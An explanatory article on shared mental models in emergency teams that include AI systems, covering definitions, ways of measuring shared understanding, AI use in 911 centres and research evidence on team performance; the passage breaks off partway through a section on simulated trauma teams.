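# Shared mental models between emergency responders and AI teammates

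## What is a shared mental model, and why do emergencies test it?

A mental model is a person's working picture of how something behaves, which they use to explain and predict it. A team has a shared mental model when its members' pictures of the task and the team are similar or compatible enough for them to anticipate one another. Psychologists developed the idea around 1990 to explain how expert teams coordinate quickly with little talk, and researchers have since applied it to surgical teams, police patrols and trauma teams, among others.

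Emergency work depends heavily on this kind of understanding, and some emergency teams now include software. Emergency centres run systems that transcribe calls, analyse them as they come in or answer callers directly. Such a system is an AI teammate if other team members depend on its outputs or actions during the incident. The word "teammate" refers only to that dependence. A responder is anyone who handles an emergency professionally: a call taker, dispatcher, paramedic, firefighter, police officer, trauma clinician or incident commander.

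*Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, a 1993 book chapter by Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse, is the usual starting point in the literature. It extended to teams an idea that psychologists already applied to individuals. *Teamwork on Patrol*, a study of police training, traces the earlier idea to Rouse and Morris. In that account, people use mental models to describe what a system is for, explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. Teams need prediction because, under stress, members cannot adapt to one another unless each can predict what the others will do and what they will need to do it. Cannon-Bowers and Salas therefore hypothesised that a team's performance depends on how far its members hold similarly organised expectations about the job and about each other.

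### The four contents

The chapter sorted those expectations under four headings. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on people working with autonomous machines, restates the headings as the equipment, the task (its procedures and constraints), the team members (their skills, strengths and weaknesses) and the team's interactions (roles, expectations and who depends on whom).

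A man collapses in his kitchen from cardiac arrest, and his daughter calls the emergency number. The dispatcher, who in this example also takes the call, asks whether he is awake and breathing normally. The daughter says he is making gasping noises. Slow gasps are a common sign that the heart has stopped, so the dispatcher sends an ambulance and coaches her through chest compressions. The ambulance crew reads the dispatcher's notes on the way, then takes over the compressions and attaches a defibrillator. Each transfer of information and responsibility, first from caller to dispatcher and then from dispatcher to crew, is called a handoff.

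| Content | What people need to expect | How a mismatch shows |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The crew's screen displays a note only after the dispatcher saves it | The dispatcher types "use back door" and does not save it; the crew knocks at the front |
| Task | Gasping is not normal breathing; compressions start at once and pause as little as possible | The crew expects a faint and leaves the defibrillator in the ambulance |
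| Team members | The daughter is alone, frightened and tiring | The dispatcher counts on ten minutes of good compressions from someone who can manage two |
| Team interaction | The dispatcher coaches until the crew has its hands on the patient; the dispatcher requests any second ambulance | Dispatcher and crew each assume that the other has requested it |

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), drawing on earlier team research, defines a team as two or more people who have common goals and assigned roles and who depend on one another. By that definition, the daughter joins the team about a minute into the call, when the dispatcher gives her a job, even though she has no training and doesn't know what anyone else will do.

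Later researchers often group the four headings into two, *taskwork* (what the team is doing, and with what) and *teamwork* (who is in the team and how they work together). *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000) measured task models and team models separately in an experiment where 56 pairs of students flew simulated combat missions. The distinction is useful for thinking about AI because software can represent a lot of taskwork, such as the sounds that go with cardiac arrest, without representing any teamwork, such as what the dispatcher has already noticed.

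The four headings leave out time, which is most of the difficulty in a cardiac arrest. *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale*, a questionnaire for teams, adds it. According to the scale, members need to agree on which equipment to use, what to do, with whom, how, and when the work has to be finished.

### Compatible models, not identical ones

The dispatcher's and paramedic's mental models have to be compatible where their work overlaps: the address, the way in, what has happened to the patient so far, and who does what on arrival. Neither needs to know every detail of the other's job, such as how to set a defibrillator or which questions are on the dispatcher's list.

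Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021), in *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*, picture a shared mental model as a Venn diagram in which each member's model is a circle and the overlap is the shared part. Every pair of circles can overlap even when no region belongs to all of them. For example, the daughter and the dispatcher both know when the man collapsed, the dispatcher and the crew both know the route, and the daughter and the crew can both see his colour once the crew is in the kitchen. Each pair could feel well coordinated, yet the paramedic deciding on treatment doesn't know the time of collapse, which the daughter and the dispatcher have known all along.

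Some gaps are also more dangerous than others. Merry and colleagues point out that if two people each think they are responsible for a critical task, both will do it, but if each thinks the other is responsible, neither will. Duplicated effort is usually survivable, but a patient may die if nobody requests a second ambulance.

Complete overlap between members' models would be wasteful and could do harm. *A cognitive perspective on health systems integration*, a Canadian study of health organisations, defines "shared" as similar and overlapping. It adds that differing views probably improve a decision while people are still forming a strategy, and that common views help once they act on it. Organisations can keep those stages weeks apart, but an ambulance crew may move back and forth between them within a minute, so its members need to act together on the plan and still speak up when it looks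 wrong. Members can also agree on a model that is false. If the daughter, dispatcher and crew all mistook the man's gasps for normal breathing, their models would match perfectly, but he would get no compressions. Researchers therefore score similarity (how far members' models agree with each other) separately from accuracy (how far they agree with the facts or an expert standard).

### Neighbouring ideas

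Writers do not always distinguish *shared mental model* from several related terms. *Team cognition* is the umbrella term for what a team knows together and how it comes to know it.

*Situation awareness* is knowing what is happening now, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley proposed these three levels. The dispatcher's situation awareness is about this man at this minute, whereas the dispatcher already had a mental model of cardiac arrest before the call and uses it to recognize that a report of gasping is a reason to start compressions. The two concepts are close enough that robot designers base a robot's mental model on situation awareness. According to *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (2024), a typical robot's mental model contains the procedure for the task, the state of the surroundings relative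 to that procedure, and what both imply for the immediate future, one element for each of Endsley's levels.

*Common ground* is what people in a conversation know that they all know, and they build it by stating, checking and confirming information. If a dispatcher and a paramedic have each read the address on a screen, their mental models match. The address becomes common ground when the paramedic reads it back and the dispatcher confirms it, because each can then rely on the other knowing it. Both differ from *transactive memory*, the psychologists' term for knowledge of who knows what. For example, the paramedic does not need to know which drugs the patient takes if the paramedic knows that the patient's daughter does.

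### Why emergencies are a hard case

Teams differ in how much their members need to anticipate one another. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), who reviewed research on measuring shared mental models, placed action teams in medicine and the military at one end of a spectrum and knowledge-based teams, such as software designers and management consultants, at the other. Action teams do highly interdependent, time-sensitive work in changing conditions, so their mental models need to be similar in ways that let members foresee each other's needs and synchronise their actions. Consultants who discover that they understood a brief differently can redo the work, but teams doing high-tempo work can't control the pace of events, and a late decision can be as harmful as a wrong one.

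In a presentation on expert teams, Salas, who co-wrote the 1993 chapter, said such teams face information overload, severe time pressure, severe consequences of error, bad physical conditions, pressure to perform or to command, and problems spread over several people in different places. The cardiac arrest call has nearly all of these. The dispatcher can hear the kitchen but not see it, and the crew won't see it until after the minutes that matter most. Some of the choices also can't be reversed, since an ambulance on its way to this house is not available to the next one, and brain tissue does not recover from a pause that lasts too long.

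Emergency teams are also often teams of strangers. Dispatcher and crew may never have met, and neither has met the daughter. *Contextualizing the tone of the operating room in practice*, drawing on an analysis of the concept in healthcare, lists the conditions for a shared model to emerge: at least two people working on the same task, communication between them, and knowledge of the context, including each member's role, the relevant protocols and what the task requires. People who meet at the incident share a task immediately but have almost no time to communicate, so they have to rely on the knowledge of roles and protocols they bring from training. A paramedic who has never worked with this dispatcher still knows what dispatchers do. The paramedic's model is mostly of the role, with details about the person added later if there is time.

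Fixed command structures help for the same reason, since nobody has to negotiate who decides. But someone low in the hierarchy may see that the leader has misread the situation and hesitate to say so. The team then acts on the leader's model while appearing to share it.

Research on shared mental models is weakest for the teams that most need it. *Understanding teamwork in rapidly deployed interprofessional teams in intensive and acute care*, a review of earlier reviews, found shared mental models to be essential in teams whose members seldom or irregularly attend meetings, but most of its evidence came from teams of a single profession. A cardiac arrest call involves at least two professions and an amateur. An AI teammate would add a role that the others did not learn in training, unless someone had taught it to them.

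### Coordinating without speaking

Shared models matter under these conditions because they can let people coordinate without talking, which researchers call *implicit coordination*. Suppose the crew is two minutes from the house. The dispatcher uses a task model to predict that the crew will want to go straight to the patient, and a team model to predict that the crew cannot know the front door is locked. Without anyone asking, the dispatcher sends the daughter to open it between rounds of compressions, or tells the crew to use the back door. The crew must also expect dispatchers to deal with access. Otherwise, the crew will still spend radio time asking about it, or two people will do the same job.

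Lyons and colleagues report that members of high-performing teams ask fewer questions and still get the information they need, because their teammates pass it on before anyone asks. They also report that teams whose members volunteer information generally do better than teams whose members do not. Team members build shared models by talking during training, in briefings and in short updates during the incident, and then rely on those models when there is no time to talk.

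A quiet radio may mean that the crew's mental models match and everyone has the information they need, or that the models differ and the crew does not know what it is missing. Implicit coordination therefore depends on someone noticing when it fails. Human teams have some protection because members also track what their teammates believe. *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* describes how people who think a teammate's model is wrong, or suspect that their own is out of date, change their plans or say something.

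### What it means for an AI to have a model

Engineers and psychologists speak of an AI's model of its task and team, although software has no mind in any sense that these definitions need. On a working definition, an AI has such a model if it maintains representations of the task and the team (variables, stored records, learned parameters) and these shape its behaviour in ways that fit the task and the teammates. The analysis of teamwork does not depend on whether the system experiences anything. Merry and colleagues similarly define a model as a simplified representation that helps someone understand, predict and possibly control a thing, and they apply the definition to both people and programs. In their view, asking an AI for an explanation is like asking a colleague what they are thinking.

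*Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (2023) describes software that follows several people through a simulated urban search and rescue mission. The software maintains a probabilistic graphical model, a network of variables in which evidence about one shifts the probabilities of others. Some variables represent what each rescuer believes. Another represents the team's shared mental model, which nobody can observe directly, so the software infers it from the rest. It updates its estimates in real time as people act. The purpose is to detect when one rescuer's beliefs start to differ from the facts or from the other rescuers' beliefs, so that the software could step in and correct them.

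By contrast, a simpler system could monitor the cardiac arrest call and raise an alert when the audio suggests an arrest. It would have a narrow task model. If it had no model of the dispatcher, it would raise the same alert whether the dispatcher had missed the gasping or was already counting compressions aloud. A system that also tracked what the dispatcher had recognised could withhold the alert in the second case. An evaluator could test for this difference in behaviour by changing what the dispatcher has said and checking whether the alert changes too. With a large language model, behaviour may be most of the evidence available, since no variable inside it is labelled "what the dispatcher believes".

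Not everyone accepts that this amounts to sharing. *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (2024) argues that it remains unclear how people and machines could share a mental model when no robotic system contains a workable computational version of one. The paper takes this point from work by Scheutz, who had tried to supply such a version with DeLoach and Adams in *A Framework for developing and using shared mental models in human-agent teams* (2017). Their framework starts from the same contents as the psychologists' models (task, equipment, team members and roles) and from how people use them to track goals, subgoals and planned states. The search and rescue software partly answers the objection because it explicitly represents the team's model, though in a simulation with a known set of possible beliefs. *The role of shared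 mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a theoretical review, finds it unclear how the concept changes when some members are AI agents, under what conditions such models form and how to quantify them.

In practice, the sharing often runs one way. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) observes that explanation tools can teach a person how an AI behaves and where it errs, while the AI keeps no model of the person. One-way sharing is enough for some machines. Lyons and colleagues contrast an autopilot with an autonomous drone flying as wingman. A pilot treats the autopilot as part of the controls because its behaviour is rigid and easy to verify, but has to wonder whether the drone detects the same threats and will help when needed. In a dispatch room, a transcription tool is closer to the autopilot, while a system that decides for itself when to interrupt a dispatcher is closer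 to the wingman.

### AI in emergency services at the end of 2026

Emergency centres are adopting both sorts. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported on 3 December that 42% of 911 centres in the United States are using, piloting or evaluating AI, according to the State of AI in Public Safety survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. That figure combines centres that rely on AI every day with centres that are only considering it, and the survey sampled individuals rather than counting every centre. Intrado (2026), which sells 911 technology and so has an interest in the result, reports that nearly half of 911 professionals already use AI, a figure that counts people rather than centres. Both figures suggest that AI in the dispatch room is no longer unusual.

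Carey's respondents wanted AI to begin with routine work, such as call transcription, non-emergency calls and translation, and broadly agreed that it will never replace human public safety workers. Many tools in use match that preference. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, describes software that reviews call takers' work for quality and training, and wildfire sensors that can notify a centre of a possible fire and send thermal images. For most of these tools, a user's mental model needs to include little more than what the tool produces and how often it is wrong.

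Dispatchers need to understand more about AI systems that analyse live emergency calls. EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026) describes how Seattle's fire department used AI on medical 911 calls for over two years without telling the public. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) adds that a 2019 memo had warned of possible bias over accents, disabilities and race, but the warning was not addressed before live use began in 2023. It also reports that experts now want the department to suspend the system until it completes a public evaluation. The dispute is mostly about privacy and fairness, but it is also relevant to teamwork. If such a system does worse with some accents, a dispatcher who does not know which ones has an inaccurate model of a teammate and will trust it on calls where it is less reliable.

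Automated call taking goes furthest, because the AI handles the case before any person does. Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) reports that short-staffed centres have begun to give their non-emergency calls to AI, and CISA says an assistant at one Colorado centre processes up to 40% of calls on the administrative line. Intrado holds that a person must expressly approve any decision with real-world effect, such as sending an ambulance or closing a case, before an AI system can carry it out. Even under that rule, a system that answers the phone affects when a person hears about the case. Some people call the non-emergency line about chest pain, and how soon they reach a dispatcher depends on how the software interprets their first few sentences.

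## How is shared understanding in a team measured?

A dispatch centre that puts an AI on its phone line will want to know whether the AI and the dispatchers understand a call in compatible ways. Researchers have to infer mental models from people's answers or behaviour. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* points out, following the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, that researchers are therefore building their own model of someone else's model.

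Researchers usually get each member to reveal how they think about the task or the team, then calculate how closely the results match. *Team cognition in healthcare simulation* (Evans, Evans and Lingard, 2025) divides the methods into direct ones, which test what members think, and indirect ones, which rely on behaviour or on opinions about the team. Either kind can be used before, during or after the task. Most healthcare measures are indirect and taken afterwards, when observers already know how well the team did and tend to rate its understanding accordingly.

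### Ratings, maps and card sorts

Relatedness ratings are among the most common direct methods. Researchers pick a few concepts that matter to the task, usually with help from experts, and each team member rates how related every pair is, for instance from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). *Evaluating shared mental model measures*, a comparison of techniques, used eight concepts from a combat flying game, including "find the enemy" and "protect your teammate". The lists stay short because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 28 with eight concepts to 190 with twenty.

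The simplest score is the correlation between two members' ratings. A program called Pathfinder can instead turn each member's ratings into a network. It treats closely related concepts as near each other and keeps a direct link between two concepts only if no route through other concepts is shorter. Suppose a paramedic rates "gasping" as close to "cardiac arrest", and "cardiac arrest" as close to "compressions", but sees little direct relation between "gasping" and "compressions". Pathfinder drops the direct link between those two. It would keep that link for a dispatcher who has learned to start compressions as soon as a caller mentions gasping. Researchers can then score similarity by dividing the number of links the two networks share by the number that appear in either. Lim and Klein (2006) calculated similarity both ways for 71 military combat teams and got very similar results.

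Ratings show which concepts a member thinks go together, but not in what order. To capture order, researchers ask members to arrange the concepts in sequence on a concept map, then count the links that two members' maps share. In causal maps, members also state whether one concept increases or reduces another, and how strongly. Researchers add up the differences between two members' answers and divide by the largest possible total, so 0 means identical maps.

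Card sorts are useful for finding out who team members think should do each task. Evans and colleagues describe one in which surgical team members sorted 20 tasks, such as inserting a urinary catheter and closing the incision, by when each should happen and who should do it. A similar sort could reveal, before any call, that dispatchers and ambulance crews each expect the other to request a second ambulance.

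These methods can't reveal a disagreement about anything that isn't on the list. The questions may also draw members' attention to things they had not considered, and so change the mental model being measured. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* cites three earlier comparisons, none of which found enough agreement between techniques to conclude that they measure the same thing. A similarity score therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researchers obtained it.

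### Similarity and accuracy

If a dispatcher and a paramedic separately answer ten yes/no questions about how a cardiac arrest call should go, their similarity is the share of questions they answer the same way. Their accuracy is the average share they answer correctly, according to an answer key. If they give identical answers and get six right, their similarity is 100% and their accuracy is 60%. If each gets eight right but they miss different questions, their similarity drops to 60% while their accuracy rises to 80%.

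| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Items both got right | 6 | 6 |
| Items both got wrong | 4 | 0 |
| Items only one got right | 0 | 4 |
| Similarity | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Both pairs agree on the right answer for six items, so they differ only on the other four. Pair A would coordinate smoothly on the wrong course, and comparing notes would not expose the mistake. Pair B might have trouble at the handoff, but comparing notes would expose every disagreement, and one member has the right answer each time. Neither score can replace the other, because an evaluator would prefer pair A on similarity alone and pair B on accuracy alone.

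Accuracy and similarity scores constrain each other. Two members who are right about everything must agree, and on yes/no items, two members who each score 0.8 for accuracy must have a similarity of at least 0.6. Yes/no items also make similarity look high, because two people answering at random would agree on about half of them.

Accuracy is harder to define when members have different jobs. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* lists several accuracy scores for such teams, proposed by the psychologist Nancy Cooke. Researchers can test members only on their own roles, test them on each other's roles, or check whether at least one member knows each important fact. Pair B gets full marks on the last of these. Researchers also need a set of correct answers to score against. A protocol settles whether to start compressions on a patient who is gasping, but experts may disagree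 about whether a crew should wait for the police before going in.

### Asking members how well they understand each other

A much quicker method is to ask members how well their team shares an understanding. Researchers call members' own view of this *perceived team cognition*. *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale* has 20 statements that begin "Team members have a similar understanding about", and members rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Its developers started from 314 items in earlier research. At first, people answered the items about time much as they answered those about carrying out the task, so the developers redefined the time dimension to separate the two.

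The scale takes a few minutes and works in any kind of team, whereas ratings and card sorts require a new analysis of each task. But members can be wrong about how much understanding they share. Both members of pair B could choose 7 for every statement without knowing that they disagree on four items.

*Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that people can feel better understood without performing better. In 25 pairs, one person described a route by text message and the other drew it on a map. In 13 of the pairs, the person giving directions could watch the drawing take shape. People in those pairs more often reported that they and their partners understood each other, but on average 65% of what they drew lay on the true route, against 67% in the other pairs. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from seeing the drawing. Evans and colleagues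 cite a study of emergency medicine teams in which members' ratings of their shared awareness correlated positively with their scores on a test of it, but only the test scores predicted clinical performance.

### Questions in the middle of a task

The best-known test of situation awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers stop a simulation at intervals, and team members privately answer questions about what is going on. Versions for trauma teams include the questions "What equipment may you need in the next few minutes?" and "Who is the team leader at this point?" Researchers then compare the answers with each other to measure similarity, and with the facts to measure accuracy, at that moment in the case.

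The result reflects what someone knows at that moment more than their underlying mental model. A nurse may name the right drug because the leader has just said it aloud, without knowing what should follow if it fails. Some researchers have also objected that the pauses disrupt training, although Evans and colleagues found no evidence of this, and two studies of healthcare teams reported no ill effects. The bigger limitation is that the method can't be used during a real cardiac arrest, because the team can't pause treatment.

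Chen and colleagues used shorter interruptions, in which participants spoke for 10 to 20 seconds about their goal, their partner's intention and their own reasoning when the route was a quarter, half and three-quarters complete. Afterwards, participants went through a replay and labelled what they had been thinking at each of their actions, 2,987 in all, using the earlier recordings as a reminder. Emergency services that record calls could use the replay method after real incidents, though people forget what they were thinking or give reasons that they only thought of later.

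### Coding what members say and do

Observers can also assess shared understanding from behaviour alone, for example by counting how often a leader asks for information or how often someone repeats an instruction back. This doesn't interrupt anyone and can be done with recordings of real emergencies. But many popular tools are crude. One for anaesthetists uses a single rating for situation awareness, which combines gathering information, recognising problems and anticipating events.

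Behaviour is also ambiguous, as with the crew's quiet radio. An observer who counts how often team members share information would give a low score to what Evans and colleagues call a "silent group", which hardly needs to speak. The same observer might give a high score to a team that talks constantly because its members are confused.

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, tried to get more out of talk by identifying specific mismatches in it. Twenty pairs of people played a video game with four levels of eight minutes each, set in local policing, mountain search and rescue, beach patrol and a hunt for poachers. Both players stood on the same tower. The spotter had written descriptions of the targets but could not see far. The photographer had powerful binoculars but no descriptions, and had to rely on what the spotter said. Fog or white noise made things harder partway through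 each level. One language model helped to transcribe the conversations, which people then checked, and another tracked what each player appeared to believe and looked for four kinds of discrepancy:

- a *belief contradiction*, where one player believes something and the other believes the opposite
- an *omission*, where one player's model lacks something that the other believes and that the player's role suggests they should know
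- a *false belief*, which the established facts contradict
- an *unsupported belief*, which neither the facts nor the other player's model confirms or contradicts.

The software found 1,447 discrepancies, or more than two for every minute of play. Individual pairs had between 44 and 176. Omissions were by far the most common type, while false and unsupported beliefs were rare. Many pairs contradicted each other less by the final level, but their rate of omissions changed less, which suggests that practice helped them settle disagreements more than it helped them share information.

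The count of omissions is hard to interpret because the software only analyzes what people say. A photographer who understood something but saw no need to repeat it may look the same as one who never understood it. Some omissions will also be harmless, since the players have different jobs.

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz then averaged each pair's discrepancies over the first three levels to predict its total in the fourth. The predicted and actual totals had a correlation of 0.56. They caution that this could reflect stable differences between teams. If some pairs consistently have more discrepancies than others, early counts will predict later ones even if the discrepancies don't cause further breakdowns. The analysis was also exploratory, with no hypotheses registered in advance.

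There is little evidence that the discrepancy counts track anything important. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz compared two teams on how many targets they had visually confirmed. The team with fewer discrepancies scored 8 points out of 19 and the other scored 5, and neither found the hardest target. They describe this as a strong correlation, but with only two teams, the one with fewer discrepancies had an even chance of scoring higher even if discrepancies were unrelated to performance. They report separately that the detector matches human annotators.

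Chen and colleagues' results give some support to using language models to label what people visibly do in a conversation. When labelling moves such as acknowledging and repairing a misunderstanding, GPT-5.5 agreed with human coders almost as closely (a score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect) as they agreed with one another (0.81). It was much worse at predicting people's private reasoning. Given the conversation so far, it chose the correct category of reasoning, out of six, for the person giving directions only about 30% of the time.

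### Working backwards from actions

Seo, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*, inferred mismatches between team members' mental models from their actions. In their main example, an anaesthetist gives the drug protamine near the end of heart surgery to restore normal clotting. It should be given gradually, because a single large dose can cause a life-threatening reaction. A trainee who believes the plan is a single dose has a different model from the surgeon, and a sterile drape keeps the surgeon from seeing the mistake.

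The method uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. For each member and each possible belief, the program calculates:

P(belief | actions) ∝ P(belief) × P(action 1 | belief) × P(action 2 | belief) × …

The probability of each action also depends on the state of the operation at that point. Suppose trainees with the right plan speak up at 60% of steps and those with the wrong plan at 30%. If the two plans are equally likely at the start, a trainee who stays silent for three steps has about an 84% probability of having the wrong plan. The program picks the most probable belief for each member and flags a misalignment if the beliefs differ.

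Seo and colleagues tested this on 300 simulated operations, in 155 of which the trainee had the wrong plan. When the surgeon asked for protamine, before any harm could occur, the program detected 119 of the 155 wrong plans. Its overall accuracy was 66.3%, which implies that it also raised false alarms in about 65 of the other 145 operations. About 65% of its alerts were therefore correct (its positive predictive value), but that figure depends on about half of the trainees having the wrong plan. If only one in twenty did, about one alert in twelve would be correct.

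Even these results are a best case, because the program and the simulation used the same probabilities that a person with a given belief would take each action. Nobody has those probabilities for a real trainee. In a second simulation, where a nurse might fetch the wrong item, the program caught 76% of mismatches early on and 98.5% once it had the full sequence, by which time the wrong item might already have arrived.

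*Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) replaced the table with a model learned from people. Forty participants each worked with a simulated robot to move boxes or rescue flood victims, and marked where they were heading as they played. In a later trial, the program inferred participants' intentions during the game, and paused it to suggest a plan when it calculated that a mismatch would harm the team's performance enough to justify interrupting. Teams with this coach rescued an average of 6.1 of the seven flood victims, compared with 5.3 for teams without it. But the coach had access to the whole map, which the players could not see, and it recommended the best plan. The gain may come as much from that extra information as from detecting mismatches, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

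### A formal definition

None of these methods specifies what counts as shared. *Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance* (Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues, 2011) uses a definition from an earlier conceptual analysis, *Shared mental models* (Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen, 2011). The definition starts with a set of questions that the team's models should be able to answer. A model is shared to extent θ if every member's model covers all the questions and agrees with the shared model to at least θ, and the score is the highest θ for which this holds. The choice of questions matters a great deal. A firefighter doesn't need to know the details of injuries that the ambulance crew is treating, so the set leaves out questions about them.

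Under this definition, pair A still scores 1.0, because the common model can be the answers they both gave, including the mistakes. But pair B scores 0.8 instead of 0.6. The definition compares each member with a common model rather than with the other member, and one possible common model, the answer key, matches each of them on eight items. The same answers can therefore get different sharedness scores under different definitions.

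Jonker and colleagues score each component of the model separately, multiply each score by a weight for the component's importance, and add the results. The weights sum to 1. Suppose the dispatcher and crew agree fully about the address (1.0) but only half agree about who requests more help (0.5). Equal weights give a total of 0.75. If the second component has a weight of 0.8 because the patient is likely to need a second ambulance, the total falls to 0.6.

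A small pilot tested the idea on teams of three software agents, with no people involved. The agents collected coloured blocks in a set order. When the order repeated some colours, teams that shared either what they had seen or what they intended to do finished faster than teams that shared nothing. When every colour was different, only teams that shared both did clearly better. So the right weights depend on the situation, and somebody has to choose them.

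### When a member is an AI

*Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* distinguishes people's mental models, a machine's stored representations, and whether the people's and machine's actions fit together. Evaluators can inspect some of an AI's representations directly, which they can't do with a person, but it would be a mistake to treat these as the shared model. For example, a log might show that the software stored "use back door" at 3:12, but not that the software will tell the crew or that the dispatcher knows the software has this information.

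Logs make it easier to code behaviour, since they can hold every message the AI received and sent, but interpreting those messages is harder. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that a language model can repeat its partner's terms out of linguistic habit, without any shared plan. Their test therefore has a person and an AI solve a puzzle together, and assesses common ground by how well they coordinate their actions as well as by their phrasing. Observers of emergency teams should likewise count an AI's "understood" as evidence of shared understanding only if its next action fits the message it acknowledged.

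An AI can complete relatedness ratings and card sorts in seconds, so evaluators can repeat them as often as they like. They should repeat each one with the items reworded and reordered, since either change can alter a language model's answers, and report how much the answers vary. The AI should have the same instructions and case information as it has in service. Otherwise its card sort will describe ambulance work in general rather than the division of labour at its own centre. Evaluators then need to check that the AI acts on its answers, for example by simulating a call in which somebody has to request a second ambulance.

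Questionnaires need the most change when a team includes an AI. If the AI picks 7 for "Team members have a similar understanding", its answer isn't evidence of whether they do. People's ratings are still useful as a record of their impressions, but the items should name the AI, since respondents may differ on whether "team members" includes software.

Pausing a simulated call to question team members can affect what they do next. Evaluators can avoid this for the AI by saving its state mid-call and questioning a copy while the original continues, but they still have to interrupt the people. Evaluators should ask the dispatcher what the AI has registered about the caller, and ask the AI what the dispatcher already knows.

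Evaluators could also use copies of the AI to estimate the probabilities that Seo and colleagues had to assume. They can give the AI different information, run it many times from the same point and count how often it takes each action. They can't do this with the dispatcher, whose habits may also change after a few weeks of working with the software. Walsh (2023) used this difference in *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, controlling how correct and complete the AI's model was in different groups and inferring people's decision strategies from their behaviour.

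Jonker and colleagues' definition carries over to mixed teams most easily, since it requires only answers to a common set of questions and a way to tell whether two answers mean the same thing. But an average over the whole team can mislead. If two copies of one model take calls and advise dispatchers, they will tend to give the same answers and make the same mistakes, much like pair A. Adding the second copy could raise the team's similarity score even though no person understands anything better. Evaluators should report a separate score for each pairing of a person and an AI, along with the software version, and retest after every update.

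## Does shared understanding make human emergency teams perform better?

Teams with more shared understanding tend to perform better, but the link is moderate, varies a lot between studies and may not be causal. The evidence on emergency teams is even more limited. Most of it comes from simulations with a few dozen teams at most, and some studies count what team members say without testing what they know.

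### The general evidence

In an early and influential experiment, 56 pairs of students flew simulated combat missions. *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* reports that pairs with more similar models of the task or the team went on to work together better and perform better. The quality of their teamwork accounted for the whole link between similar models and performance.

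However, *Getting on the same page*, a Dutch dissertation on emergency command teams (Van der Haar, 2014), lists the same experiment among the studies that found no significant link between similar task models and performance. Of the 11 studies listed, five found a significant link, five found none, and one found a link at the first measurement but not at the second. Van der Haar could not explain the split by the number of teams, the time pressure, the setting or the method of measurement.

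Lim and Klein found one of the clearer links between shared mental models and performance, with a standardised coefficient of 0.32 across 71 combat teams. They argued that shared models matter more under time pressure because teams can't stop to talk. Air traffic controllers also work under time pressure, but Smith-Jentsch, Mathieu and Kraiger (2005), in *Investigating linear and interactive effects of shared mental models*, found no simple link among 306 of them. Their study is unusual in using real safety and efficiency records, from 47 airports. The two kinds of model they measured did predict safety and efficiency in combination, so the value of sharing one kind depended on how far controllers shared the other.

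*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010), the best-known attempt to combine such results, pooled 65 studies of 3,738 teams. Team cognition had a correlation of 0.38 with performance, after correction for imprecise measurement, so it statistically accounts for about 14% of the variation in performance. If both measures follow a bell curve, a team in the top half for team cognition has about a 62% chance of being in the top half for performance.

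The correlation between team cognition and performance was 0.44 when people judged performance and 0.31 when researchers used an objective measure, such as the number of targets destroyed. Judges may give a team credit for looking well coordinated. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also found that teamwork behaviour and cohesion together explained 11.6% of the variation in performance, and that adding team cognition raised the total to 18.4%.

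They expected shared models to matter most in action teams, the category that includes emergency crews. Instead, the link with performance was weakest there:

| Type of team | Correlation of performance with similar or accurate models | Correlation of performance with transactive memory (who knows what) |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Project | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Decision-making | 0.40 | 0.30 |

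Based on these figures, an ambulance crew might gain more from knowing which colleague has the patient's drug list than from all having the same picture of the case. But the action category also includes sports and assembly teams, and a later analysis did not find the same advantage for transactive memory across teams in general. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017), in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, repeated the analysis with 128 studies. The overall correlation with performance barely changed, at 0.35, but similar or accurate models now had a stronger correlation (0.39) than transactive memory (0.29). In 2010 the correlations were 0.32 and 0.44 respectively.

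*Conditioning team cognition* (2023), a later analysis of 107 studies, suggests why action teams might depend less on shared models. It concludes that team cognition matters most when a team's composition, leadership, structure and technology give it little other support. Emergency teams usually have ranks, protocols and defined roles, which could partly substitute for shared understanding. If so, shared understanding should matter most in incidents that the protocols don't cover.

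### Trauma teams and the 23% figure

Writers on emergency medicine sometimes cite a finding that shared mental models explain 23% of the variation in team performance. It comes from *Teamwork skills, shared mental models, and performance in simulated trauma teams* (Westli, Johnsen and colleagues, 2010), a study of recordings of 27 Norwegian trauma teams totalling 139 clinicians. The teams treated simulated patients in their own hospitals, with their usual equipment and roles.

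Three psychologists counted behaviours that people with a shared model should show, such as updating the team on the situation and giving information or help before anyone asks. Two experienced clinicians separately rated each team's medical care, using a score based on five parts of the standard trauma assessment and a single overall mark.

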